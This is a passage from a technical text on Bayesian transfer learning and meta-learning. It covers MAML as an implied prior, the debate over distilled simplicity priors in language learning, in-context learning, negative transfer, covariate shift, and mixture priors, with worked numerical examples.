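p = h·r/(1 − r)

With h = 5 and η = 0.05, the implied prior fades as training goes on:

| Steps | Share of the starting distance left | Implied precision | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 2.31 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 33 |

This also explains the earlier example, in which four steps moved a weight from 1 to 2.03, almost exactly the value obtained with a prior of variance ½. The formula gives an implied variance of 0.52 for those four steps.

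Grant and colleagues use the general version of this result, which Santos proved in 1996. In linear regression with squared error, k steps of gradient descent from θ give exactly the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. The prior's covariance depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the new task's loss.

The outer loop then corresponds to estimating the prior's centre in a hierarchical model, except that MAML replaces the integral over each task's weights with the single setting w′. Grant and colleagues also tried a Laplace approximation to the integral, which accounts for uncertainty about each task's weights, and reported better results on a standard image benchmark.

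### What the implied prior leaves out

In the four-task example, the training tasks had means of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. Because their losses have the same curvature, MAML would put θ at the average, 1.0, however many inner steps it took. That is the right centre for the hierarchical prior, but means of 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 would give the same θ, so MAML's result contains no information about how much the tasks differ.

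With a learned starting point, the step size and the number of steps have to take the place of the prior's spread. The fifth task had five observations averaging 1.8, and the hierarchical prior gave an estimate of 1.32. If the loss is an average over examples, its curvature is 1, and five gradient steps of size 0.1 from 1.0 reach 1.33. With 100 observations and the same average, the hierarchical estimate rises to 1.74, but five steps still reach only 1.33, and matching the hierarchical estimate takes about 25. Unlike an ordinary prior, a starting point loses its influence as data accumulate only if training also runs longer.

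The implied spread also depends on the new task. For four gradient steps of size 0.05, the implied precision is about 5 in a nearly flat direction and 0.06 in a direction with curvature 15. The prior is therefore loosest in the directions where the new data are most informative, regardless of what was learned about those directions from the training tasks. One remedy is to learn a separate step size for each weight along with θ. A weight with a step size of zero never moves, as if its prior variance were zero. Grant and colleagues point out that a learned matrix of step sizes could also encode correlations between weights.

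### Does the Gaussian reading survive in real networks?

For nonlinear networks, Grant and colleagues claim only that the adapted weights are the mode of some implicit posterior. This claim is weak because one can construct a posterior with its mode at almost any setting of the weights.

Sinha and Druga (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Neural Fields Encode Adaptation Geometry*. They used small networks that map a pixel's position to its brightness, so each fitted network stores one image. With Reptile, they learned a starting point for each class of image, such as each handwritten digit. They then fitted a new image from every starting point, minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the squared distance the weights moved, and recorded the lowest total.

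Next they tried to predict that total by replacing each network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. As in Park and colleagues' method, this turns the starting weights into a Gaussian distribution over outputs. Its mean is the image that those weights produce, and its covariance depends on how the output responds to small changes in the weights.

With 100 labelled digits, the predicted and actual totals had a rank correlation of 0.955 for one architecture and gave the same class for 88% of images. When Sinha and Druga kept the central images but exchanged the covariances between classes, these figures fell to 0.770 and 59%. For a second architecture, the correlation was 0.853 with the original covariances and 0.466 with the exchanged ones. A starting point therefore implies a spread over *functions*, because some changes in output require less movement from it than others.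 However, these experiments explicitly penalised movement, so they support the Gaussian approximation but don't test whether early stopping can replace the penalty.

### Distilling a simplicity prior

The strongest practical claim that MAML learns a prior comes from language research. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Yang and Piantadosi built a Bayesian learner that can work out many such rules from ten or fewer examples. It searches through definitions made of a few basic operations, and its prior favours short definitions.

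In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a neural network the same preference. They defined a similar prior, sampled languages from it, and ran 25,000 rounds of MAML on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a string one symbol at a time. They then trained the network on the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi used.

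The meta-trained network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most five minutes per language, whereas the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week.

A neural network can also learn from data that are too complicated for the Bayesian learner. The 2023 preprint of the same paper describes training a network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents said to their children. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, was 19.67 with the meta-trained starting weights and 19.75 with random ones. The benefit was larger for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text, where perplexity was 51.2 with the meta-trained weights and 57.4 with random ones. The meta-trained network also did better on deeply repeated structures, such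 as long chains of prepositional phrases.

A separate comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that these simulations do not show rapid learning of English. The improvement on the full text was only 0.4%, so the claim of rapid English learning depends on the smaller datasets and the targeted tests.

### Mechanisms or a prior

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, accept that meta-training helps but dispute that it does so by giving the network a preference for simple languages. If it did, meta-training on complicated languages should make the network worse at learning simple rules from few examples. They generated 5,000 languages that varied in the length of their shortest description, then meta-trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly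 on complicated ones. The two groups performed about equally well.

They also meta-trained networks on a single language. If meta-learning learns a prior, this should be disastrous, since the prior would put all its probability on that language. Meta-training barely helped when the language needed only a fixed amount of memory, as with the strings a, aa, aaa and so on. But with some languages that need more memory, such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ (n copies of a, then n of b, then n of c), it could help as much as meta-training on all 5,000 languages.

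Goodale and colleagues conclude that the starting weights contain useful mechanisms, probably counters, which the network can apply to a new language. Meta-training didn't help when they repeated the experiments with GRUs, a related type of network that, unlike LSTMs, can't count.

This is good evidence against the idea that the network copies the distribution its training languages came from, but weaker evidence against the idea that it learned a prior at all. A Gaussian centred on weights that let the network count would give a fair amount of probability to many languages that require counting, even if all the training strings came from one of them. Goodale and colleagues make a similar distinction in noting that Grant and colleagues showed MAML learns *a* prior, which need not be the one the designer had in mind.

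Some details also weaken the contrast. The experiments with one language shuffled the symbols from one batch to the next, so the network still faced many slightly different tasks. The "complicated" languages were only moderately complex, because their descriptions had a maximum length. And Goodale and colleagues inferred the counters from performance, without looking for them inside the networks.

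### Longer training and longer strings

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, raise the more basic objection that a prior belongs in the objective, where it keeps restraining the weights however long training lasts. McCoy and Griffiths instead adapted their network to each language by minimising the ordinary loss, with only 6 to 15 passes through the data on small training sets.

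Well and colleagues continued this training to 55 passes on all 56 languages, with 10 or 100 examples of each. The training loss kept falling while the loss on a million test strings rose, most visibly for languages whose test strings rarely appeared in the training set. Changing the optimiser made no significant difference.

They take the overfitting as confirmation that no meaningful prior remained. But the early-stopping account also predicts overfitting, since an implied prior that fades during training can't prevent it if the run is long. The experiment does rule out a prior that persists on its own.

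Well and colleagues have three objections to the early-stopping account as well:

- The exact equivalence holds for linear regression, and an LSTM trained on strings of symbols is very far from that.
- Even if the starting weights imply some prior, nothing makes it match the symbolic one.
- McCoy and Griffiths fixed the number of passes in advance, so nothing adjusts the balance between fitting the data and staying close to the start.

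The third objection raises the same difficulty as the example with five and 100 observations. McCoy and Griffiths are right to use more passes for larger training sets, but they chose the schedule by hand.

The other part of the criticism is about how well the network learned the rules. McCoy and Griffiths used a score based on the 25 most frequent strings of each language. For aⁿbⁿ, many of those strings occur in the training data, so a network can score perfectly without learning to count. Well and colleagues therefore checked whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right place for every n up to 1,000.

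| Training strings of aⁿbⁿ | Longest n in training | Score on frequent strings | Largest n with correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

The Bayesian learner gets every n right because it infers the rule itself. The LSTM's failure is therefore real, though strings longer than n = 38 make up only about one in five million in this language. Its average loss matters more in practice, and was 12% above the optimum after 1,000 examples. Such rare strings contribute almost nothing to that average, so the network's probabilities must also have been inaccurate for common strings.

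The first row of the table shows that after ten examples, none longer than n = 4, the network ended strings correctly up to n = 51. It can't have memorised those, so the starting weights must already have contained something close to a counter, as Goodale and colleagues suspected. Further training on the language did not improve the counter, and after 1,000 examples the network ended strings correctly only up to n = 38. These figures come from only one of the 40 meta-trained networks that McCoy and Griffiths released, so the exact numbers may vary.

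McCoy and Griffiths commented on an earlier version of this criticism, but they seem not to have published a reply as of early December 2026. Their weaker claim that meta-training gave the network a useful inductive bias still stands. The evidence does not support their stronger claim that the network acquired the particular simplicity prior they wrote down.

### Structure in the adapted weights

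*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) examines the weights that a meta-trained network reaches after adaptation. In the simplest experiment, each task was to generate strings that alternate between two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". After MAML, a small transformer could learn any such pair from one gradient step on 100 examples.

They then added and subtracted whole sets of adapted weights. For example, they took the weights for the pair (1, 5), added those for (2, 6) and subtracted those for (2, 5). If the weights encode the two numbers separately, the combined weights should generate the pair (1, 6), even though no network trained on it. They did so almost perfectly, with an average score of 1.00 over 100 such combinations and ten meta-trained starting points. Scores were lower in harder settings, such as 0.79 for transformers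 when the tasks differed in whether a symbol appeared an odd or even number of times.

Combining weights adapted from *different* meta-trained starting points failed completely. The structure therefore exists only around a particular starting point, which fits Sinha and Druga's finding that a starting point determines which changes to the network's function are easy to make.

Tenenbaum and McCoy propose that meta-learning organises the directions in which later training moves the weights. This is compatible with both useful mechanisms and an implied prior over functions. Their work doesn't settle the dispute about simplicity, because the tasks did not vary in a way that would reveal a preference for simple rules, and the paper does not discuss Goodale and colleagues or Well and colleagues. Tenenbaum and McCoy also leave to future work whether the additive structure causes the fast learning.

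### Predicting directly from a dataset

All the methods so far end with weights that suit the new task. Another family of methods skips this step and trains one network to take a whole dataset D and a new input x, and output a distribution q(y|x, D) over the label y. The network is trained on many datasets, with some labels hidden in each, to minimise −log q of the hidden labels.

A simple case shows why this produces Bayesian predictions. Suppose half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The network is given one toss of a random coin and has to predict the next. If the first toss is heads, Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability that the coin favours heads, so the probability of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Over many pairs of tosses, 82% of first heads are followed by another head. The loss is lowest when the network outputs that frequency,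 so it learns to give the Bayesian answer without computing a posterior over coins.

The main versions differ in where the datasets come from:

- **Neural processes**, the family that includes the Bayesian neural network process, usually learn from a collection of related datasets. Many of them summarise each dataset in a short random code, as Lacoste and colleagues' deep prior does.
- **Prior-fitted networks** learn from artificial datasets that a computer draws from a prior chosen by the designer. One could, for instance, draw random weights for a small network and use it to label random inputs.
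- **In-context learning** is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. As Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, explain, one can view this too as amortised prediction, although it emerges from training on text and nobody specified the prior.

The main advantage of direct prediction is speed, since a new task takes one pass through the network instead of a training run. Direct prediction also avoids several difficulties with posteriors over weights. It requires no stored covariance or tuned scaling factor, and shuffling the hidden units of the network that generated a dataset doesn't change the labels.

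Mittal and colleagues instead trained networks to read a dataset and return a posterior over the weights of a small model. One version learned from datasets paired with the weights that had generated them. Its squared error on a nonlinear regression problem with 25 inputs was 539, compared with 103 for a version trained with the variational objective. The first version probably did worse because its training pushes the posterior to cover every reordering of the right weights, while the second can settle on one.

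They also compared the single-pass approach with methods that start from scratch on each dataset. On the same problem, ordinary optimisation had an error of 104 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 98, so the better amortised version was only slightly less accurate. The gap was larger for linear regression with 100 inputs, where the errors were 29.4 for the amortised version, 25.1 for optimisation and 18.7 for Monte Carlo.

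In return, one gives up control over the prior. The prior is only implicit in the predictor's weights, so one can't inspect its centre, widen it by a factor λ or add it as a penalty when fine-tuning another network. Changing it requires retraining the predictor on different datasets. The new dataset also has to fit into the predictor's input, and if the approximation is poor for that dataset, one can't improve it by running the single pass for longer.

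### Meta-learning against plain pretraining

Pretraining minimises the total loss across all the training tasks. MAML minimises the loss after adaptation, which can lead to a different starting point. Suppose a model has one weight and there are two training tasks. The first task's loss is lowest when the weight is 0 and has curvature 1, and the second task's loss is lowest when the weight is 1 and has curvature 5. On a new task of either kind, training will take four steps of size 0.05.

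| | Pretraining | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Total loss before adaptation | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Total loss after four steps | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Pretraining gives a starting point nearer to the second task's optimum because that task's loss is steeper. MAML starts nearer to the first task's optimum, since gradient descent learns the second task quickly anyway. With ten steps, MAML would start at 0.04. This starting point is therefore a poor estimate of a typical task's weights, and it depends on the number of steps used in meta-training. If the two curvatures were equal, both methods would start at 0.5.

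Tenenbaum and McCoy gave pretraining and MAML the same number of training steps and the same amount of data per step. After quick adaptation, the pretrained networks scored below 0.1 in every setting, whereas MAML's transformers scored 1.00 on the alternating numbers. When trained until performance stopped improving, the pretrained networks also reached 1.0. MAML's benefit was therefore faster learning, and the test favoured MAML because it used roughly the conditions MAML optimises for. McCoy and Griffiths likewise found that pretraining worked poorly for transferring their simplicity bias.

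On more varied problems, the advantage is smaller or absent. In 2023, Miranda and colleagues compared MAML with pretraining on 21 benchmarks for learning from few examples, using the same architecture and optimiser and training every model to convergence. On average, pretraining did better when the tasks in a benchmark were similar and MAML did better when they were diverse, but both differences were less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The two-task example fits this pattern, since the starting points coincide when the tasks have the same shape and move apart as the tasks become less alike.

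The language-model experiments by Zhang and colleagues also gave mixed results. For Qwen2, Reptile did better than ordinary adapters trained on one task at a time, but for Llama 3 it did worse.

### Four ways to carry knowledge over

The sizes in this table are for a ResNet-50 without its final layer, at 4 bytes per number.

| | What it stores | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
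| Starting point from pretraining | One setting of the weights (0.09 GB) | One pretraining run, then ordinary fine-tuning | Training from these weights leads to a good solution for the new task |
| Learned prior | A centre and a spread (0.66 GB with five joint directions) | Extra passes or many training tasks to estimate the spread, then fine-tuning and usually a search for λ | The spread reflects how far a new task's weights may differ |
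| MAML | One setting of the weights (0.09 GB), for use with a chosen step size and number of steps | Many training tasks and gradients through the inner steps, then a few steps per new task | New tasks resemble the training tasks and get a similar amount of data and training |
| Direct prediction | The weights of a predictor, with the prior implicit in them | Long training on many datasets, then one pass per new dataset | The new dataset resembles the training datasets and fits into the predictor's input |

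## What happens when the new task is unlike the training tasks?

Suppose every training task is a straight line through the origin with a slope near 1, and all the inputs lie between 0 and 1. A new task can differ from these in three ways. It may have a familiar slope but require predictions at inputs near 10. It may have a new slope that still fits the pattern, such as 1.4. Or it may be something the training tasks gave no reason to expect, such as a line with a slope of −3 or a curve.

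A learned prior works best when the new task has a slope of 1.4, because the prior's spread describes how much slopes usually vary. When only the inputs change, the old weights may still be right, but predictions can now depend on weights that the old inputs never tested. When the slope is −3, the prior pulls the estimate away from the true value until the new data outweigh it.

### Negative transfer

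Negative transfer occurs when what a model carries over from training tasks makes it do worse on a new task. *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) calls preventing it a major open problem.

It can happen even when the prior is correct. Take a model with one weight, the mean of a stream of noisy numbers. Let the prior have centre c and variance τ², and let the new task have true mean m and n observations with noise variance σ². Compared with simply averaging the observations, the prior lowers the expected squared error exactly when

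(m − c)² < 2τ² + σ²/n

The four-task example gave the prior N(1, 0.132). With five observations of noise variance 1, this prior reduces the expected squared error if the new task's true mean lies within 0.68 of 1. About 6% of tasks drawn from the prior fall outside this range. The harm is small just outside it, but the error grows with the square of the distance from 1. If the true mean is 4, the expected squared error is 3.30 with the prior and 0.20 without it.

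In this model, enough data will eventually correct any error. But if a prior gives no probability to the true value, the harm never goes away, as *A Bayesian approach to (online) transfer learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) shows. In the paper's example, a coin from the training task lands heads with probability 0.8. The learner is certain that the new coin's probability is within 0.1 of that, but it is really 0.6. With more tosses, the estimate converges to 0.7, the lowest value the prior allows.

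From then on, the extra loss per toss is 0.023, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true coin and the closest coin the prior allows. Over 1,000 tosses, this comes to about 23. A learner who ignored the old coin and started from a uniform prior would lose only about 2.7 more in total than someone who knew the true probability.

A prior avoids this if it has positive density around the new task's true parameters. A Gaussian prior always does, because its density is never zero. But the density can be extremely small, which Wu and colleagues note can also cause negative transfer. They show that, with enough data, the prior adds log(1/density) to the total loss, where the density is the prior's value at the true parameters. If the true mean is 4, the density of N(1, 0.132) there is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which adds 34 to the loss. The much broader prior N(0, 100) adds only 3.3.

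These theorems assume that different parameters always give different distributions over the data. Neural networks violate this assumption because shuffling their hidden units changes the parameters but not the outputs. The theorems can therefore suggest what can go wrong with a network, but their guarantees don't apply to it.

### New inputs, same rule

When the inputs change, averaging over an accurate posterior can be much worse than a single setting of the weights. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) investigated a case from the earlier HMC experiments on CIFAR-10. The average had beaten the MAP estimate on ordinary test images, but it scored 44% on heavily pixelated ones, where the MAP estimate scored 69%.

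The cause is easiest to see with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it don't affect the training loss. Their posterior therefore equals their prior, and each posterior sample gives them random values. If noise later brightens the corners, the network multiplies the new pixel values by these random weights. The MAP estimate avoids this problem because the penalty on large weights pushes the unused ones to zero.

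Suppose 100 such pixels feed into one hidden unit, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. If every pixel is 1, their combined contribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across posterior samples. In a model that is linear in its weights, these contributions would average to zero. But if the unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, the contributions raise its average output from 0 to 0.40.

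Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some linear combination of the inputs is constant across the training data, and black pixels are one example. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, it happens when the combination is constant across all patches. Noise tends to break such relationships, whereas shifting or rotating an image tends to preserve them. This matches the experiments, in which noise did more damage. When a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, model averaging was nearly 20 points less accurate than the MAP estimate.

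Their remedy is a prior for the first layer that is narrow wherever the inputs don't vary:

N(0, αC + εI)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs are constant, the prior variance is only ε. The prior uses no labels, so it does not count them twice. It made model averaging competitive with ensembles in most tests, though averaging still did worse than the MAP estimate when the images' contrast changed. Convolutional networks on digits needed another prior that restricted the sum of the weights.

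This problem matters for transfer even without an obvious shift, because a small new dataset leaves most first-layer directions unconstrained. Ten images, for example, vary in at most nine directions, however many pixels they have. Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging over the posterior can do worse than the MAP estimate when data are very scarce. A prior learned from millions of varied photographs should help by constraining many of those first-layer directions in advance.

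How much the learned prior helps may depend on how the old posterior is approximated. In a direction that the training task left unconstrained, a Laplace approximation keeps the variance of the original prior, and the scaling factor λ then increases it. SWAG instead estimates variance from how far the weights move during training, and weights that don't affect the loss barely move. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that SWAG holds up under distribution shift because it stays close to the MAP estimate. A less faithful approximation of the posterior may therefore be a safer prior in this respect.

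Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested a milder shift using CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs collected much as the original CIFAR-10 images were. But networks trained on CIFAR-10 consistently do much worse on these photographs. Across training-set sizes, sampling with the learned prior was more accurate on them than fine-tuning or sampling with a generic prior.

On CIFAR-10.1, the average did not collapse as it had on pixelated images. The learned prior led there, but it had also been more accurate on the original CIFAR-10 test set, so its lead may reflect better general accuracy rather than extra robustness. Harvey and colleagues later found that the fine-tuning baseline was weak, but their retuned comparison did not include CIFAR-10.1.

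### Posteriors from several domains

Training a network on several kinds of input, or domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, can help prepare it for new ones. In domain generalisation, the network is then used on an unseen domain without any labelled examples from it. There are no new labels for updating a distribution over its weights, so the distribution learned in training has to be used for prediction unchanged.

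Shen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Domain Invariant Learning via Posterior Generalization of Parameter Distributions*, fit a diagonal Gaussian posterior to each training domain and average these posteriors. They then replace the average with a single Gaussian, using the same formulas that update the prior in a hierarchical model. Each weight's variance in this Gaussian is the average of its variances across domains plus the variance of its means. To justify the averaging, they assume that each domain contains information common to all domains and independent information of its own, and they average over the domain-specific information.

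When domains disagree, averaging their posteriors widens the prior, whereas multiplying them narrows it. Suppose two domains give a weight means of 0 and 2, each with variance 0.01. Multiplying the posteriors, with a flat starting prior, gives mean 1 and variance 0.005. Averaging them gives mean 1 and variance 1.01, but a Gaussian with that mean and variance is still centred on a value that suits neither domain.

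Shen and colleagues keep the weights comparable by starting every domain from the same trained network and using a small learning rate. All domains share one output layer, and training continues on the combined data after each round of averaging. They report improvements on DomainBed, a collection of domain generalisation benchmarks, but these may come partly from the further training rather than from the averaged posterior alone. DomainBed is a demanding test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed in 2020 that, under fair tuning, ordinary training on all domains together beats many specialised methods.

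### How many training tasks, and how varied

To handle a new rule of a familiar kind, the learner has to infer the general pattern from a limited number of training tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many tasks a transformer needs to do this. Each task was a linear function of eight inputs, with coefficients drawn from a standard Gaussian. The transformer received up to 16 noisy examples of a task and predicted each output from the examples before it, without changing its weights.

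They compared its predictions with two exact Bayesian solutions. One uses a prior that allows only the training tasks, so it can never fully learn a new one. The other's prior is the Gaussian distribution that all the tasks were drawn from.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the solution restricted to those tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its behaviour moved towards the Gaussian solution, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more specialised, while above it they made the transformer better at new tasks. This improvement occurred even though a specialised solution would have had a lower training loss.

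Raventós and colleagues widened the restricted prior by replacing each training task with a small Gaussian around it, using the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so widening the prior does not fully account for its performance. A prior can therefore cover the gaps between training tasks without matching the distribution they came from.

The exact threshold depends on the setup. It roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, fell with stronger weight decay, and was lower for a smaller transformer. An explicit hierarchical model should need far fewer tasks here, because it only has to estimate the 44 parameters of a Gaussian over eight coefficients, while the transformer also has to learn the form of the prior.

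Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of behaviour in regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. With an intermediate number of training tasks, the transformer first learned the general solution, then lost it as training continued. A weighted average of the two solutions closely predicted the transformer's behaviour, with weights that depended on how well each solution fitted the data and how complex it was.

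Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive when a model should switch from the general solution to the specialised one in a simpler setting. Each document consists of random words from one of D topics, and the vocabulary has K words. The general solution estimates a word's probability from how often it has already appeared in the document, and the amount of text needed to learn it does not depend on D. The specialised solution takes over once the number of training words is well above D × K, which is roughly the number of parameters that describe the topics. With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, D × K is about 16,000. Transformers matched these predictions, which had no fitted parameters.

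On this account, a fixed set of tasks will eventually produce specialisation unless something limits the network or its training. This seems to conflict with the threshold in the regression experiments. The transformer remained general at 32,768 tasks, even though the training data contained nearly 8,000 observations for each task coefficient. Limited capacity or training time may have prevented it from specialising, which would fit the smaller transformer's lower threshold. But quadrupling the smaller transformer's training time did not change its threshold, so training time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

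The variety of training tasks depends on how different they are from each other as well as how many there are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied this difference in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each task was a direction in ten dimensions, and training covered only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When this limit was below about 120 degrees, the transformer did well on directions within the training range and worse outside it. When the limit was higher, it did about equally well in every direction. With noisy data, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

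An exact Bayesian learner with the training distribution as its prior could not generalise to directions outside the training range, because its prior would give them zero probability. But full generalisation came only when the training range extended to 120 degrees from a fixed direction, which in ten dimensions includes about 94% of all directions. Partial generalisation began at 45 degrees, which includes less than 1%.

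Transformers trained on a narrow range beat ordinary least squares within that range when given only a few examples. A narrow prior is therefore better when the new task resembles the training tasks.

### Rules the training tasks did not contain

A learner can sometimes produce a function that no training task contained. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained networks to predict directly from datasets drawn from a known prior. A network trained only on step functions produced smooth curves. Another, trained only on sine waves and straight lines, could fit a sine wave with a slight slope.

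Both results follow from exact Bayesian averaging. Many steps at slightly different positions average to a smooth curve, and a sine wave averaged with a sloping line gives a sloping wave. With more training, the network's predictions for sloping waves came closer to the exact average.

But averaging can't produce every combination. In another experiment, each training function had a single step, up or down, and the new function went up and then down. An equal average of two training functions would have fitted it perfectly, but each of the two fitted part of the data very badly, so the posterior gave them little weight and the prediction was much too flat.

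When no function in the prior is right, more data can make predictions worse. Müller and colleagues show this with a fair coin and a prior that allows only a 30% or a 60% chance of heads, with equal probability. Before any tosses, the predicted chance of heads is 45%. After five heads in ten tosses it is 49.8%, almost right. After 50 heads in 100 tosses it is 60.0%, because the posterior now puts nearly all its probability on 60%, the option closer to the true 50%.

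Networks that predict directly from a dataset also approximate the posterior less accurately as the data become less probable under the prior, because their training included fewer similar examples. In one test on such data, the network copied the nearest observed value.

### Making the prior safer

The simplest safeguard is to widen the prior with λ. A related method, the power prior, raises the old data's likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1. With a Gaussian likelihood and a flat starting prior, this is the same as setting λ = 1/a. *A Principled Approach to Bayesian Transfer Learning* (Bretherton, Bon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a sampling method that chooses a efficiently. Partly trainable priors also offer some protection, because the training tasks shape only some of their weights.

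Widening the prior weakens it for familiar tasks too. A mixture mostly avoids this by adding a broad component that matters only when the learned prior fits badly. For example, the mixture could give weight 0.9 to the learned prior N(1, 0.132) and weight 0.1 to N(0, 100). The table gives the estimates from five observations with noise variance 1.

| Prior | Observations average 1.8 | Observations average 4.0 |
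|---|---|---|
| Learned, N(1, 0.132) | 1.32 | 2.19 |
| Learned, with ten times the variance | 1.69 | 3.61 |
| Mixture | 1.33 | 3.99 |
| No prior | 1.80 | 4.00 |

Bayes' rule updates the weight of each component according to how probable it made the data. For an average of 4.0, the calculation has three steps:

1. Under the learned prior, the average of five observations has variance 0.132 + 0.2 = 0.332, so its density at 4.0 is 9.0 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying by the weight of 0.9 gives 8.1 × 10⁻⁷.
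2. Under the broad component, the variance is 100.2 and the density is 0.037. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.0037.
3. The broad component therefore holds 0.0037/(0.0037 + 8.1 × 10⁻⁷) of the posterior weight, or more than 99.9%.

If the average is 1.8, the broad component has only 1.6% of the posterior weight, so the estimate hardly changes. At an average of about 2.8, the two components are equally probable, and we can't tell from the data whether the task is familiar.

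The mixture also limits the possible harm. It gives any dataset at least a tenth of the probability that the broad prior alone would give it, so its total loss can exceed the broad prior's by at most log 10, or 2.3, however unusual the task is. Its total loss can exceed the learned prior's by at most log(1/0.9), or 0.11.

A mixture is harder to use for a whole network. If the broad component has 100 times the learned component's variance for each of 23.5 million weights, its density at the centre is lower by a factor of 10 for every weight. The penalty in the loss for leaving the learned prior can then reach about 54 million before the broad component dominates. A separate mixture for each weight would lower this threshold to about 4.5 per weight, but it would ignore the correlations between weights that made SWAG's covariance useful. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tried neither kind of mixture.

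Before relying on the prior, one can also check how probable the new data are. Under N(1, 0.132), an average of 1.8 is 1.4 standard deviations from the centre, which is unremarkable. An average of 4.0 is 5.2 standard deviations away, and a result at least that extreme would occur about once in five million tasks.

This check is weaker for a classifier with a new output layer. Until the new layer has learned something, the network's predictions are close to random, so almost any set of labels looks equally plausible. Bretherton and colleagues suggest judging transfer by leave-one-out cross-validation on the new task, which means fitting the model to all but one of the new examples, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for each example. Comparing the results with those from the same procedure without the old data shows whether transfer helps. With few examples, though, the comparison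 is noisy, and for a large network it can require many training runs.

Neither check can detect a later change in the inputs. To detect one, one can test whether incoming data vary in directions where the training inputs were constant, because Izmailov and colleagues found model averaging unreliable in those directions. This test needs no labels, so one can run it before making any predictions.
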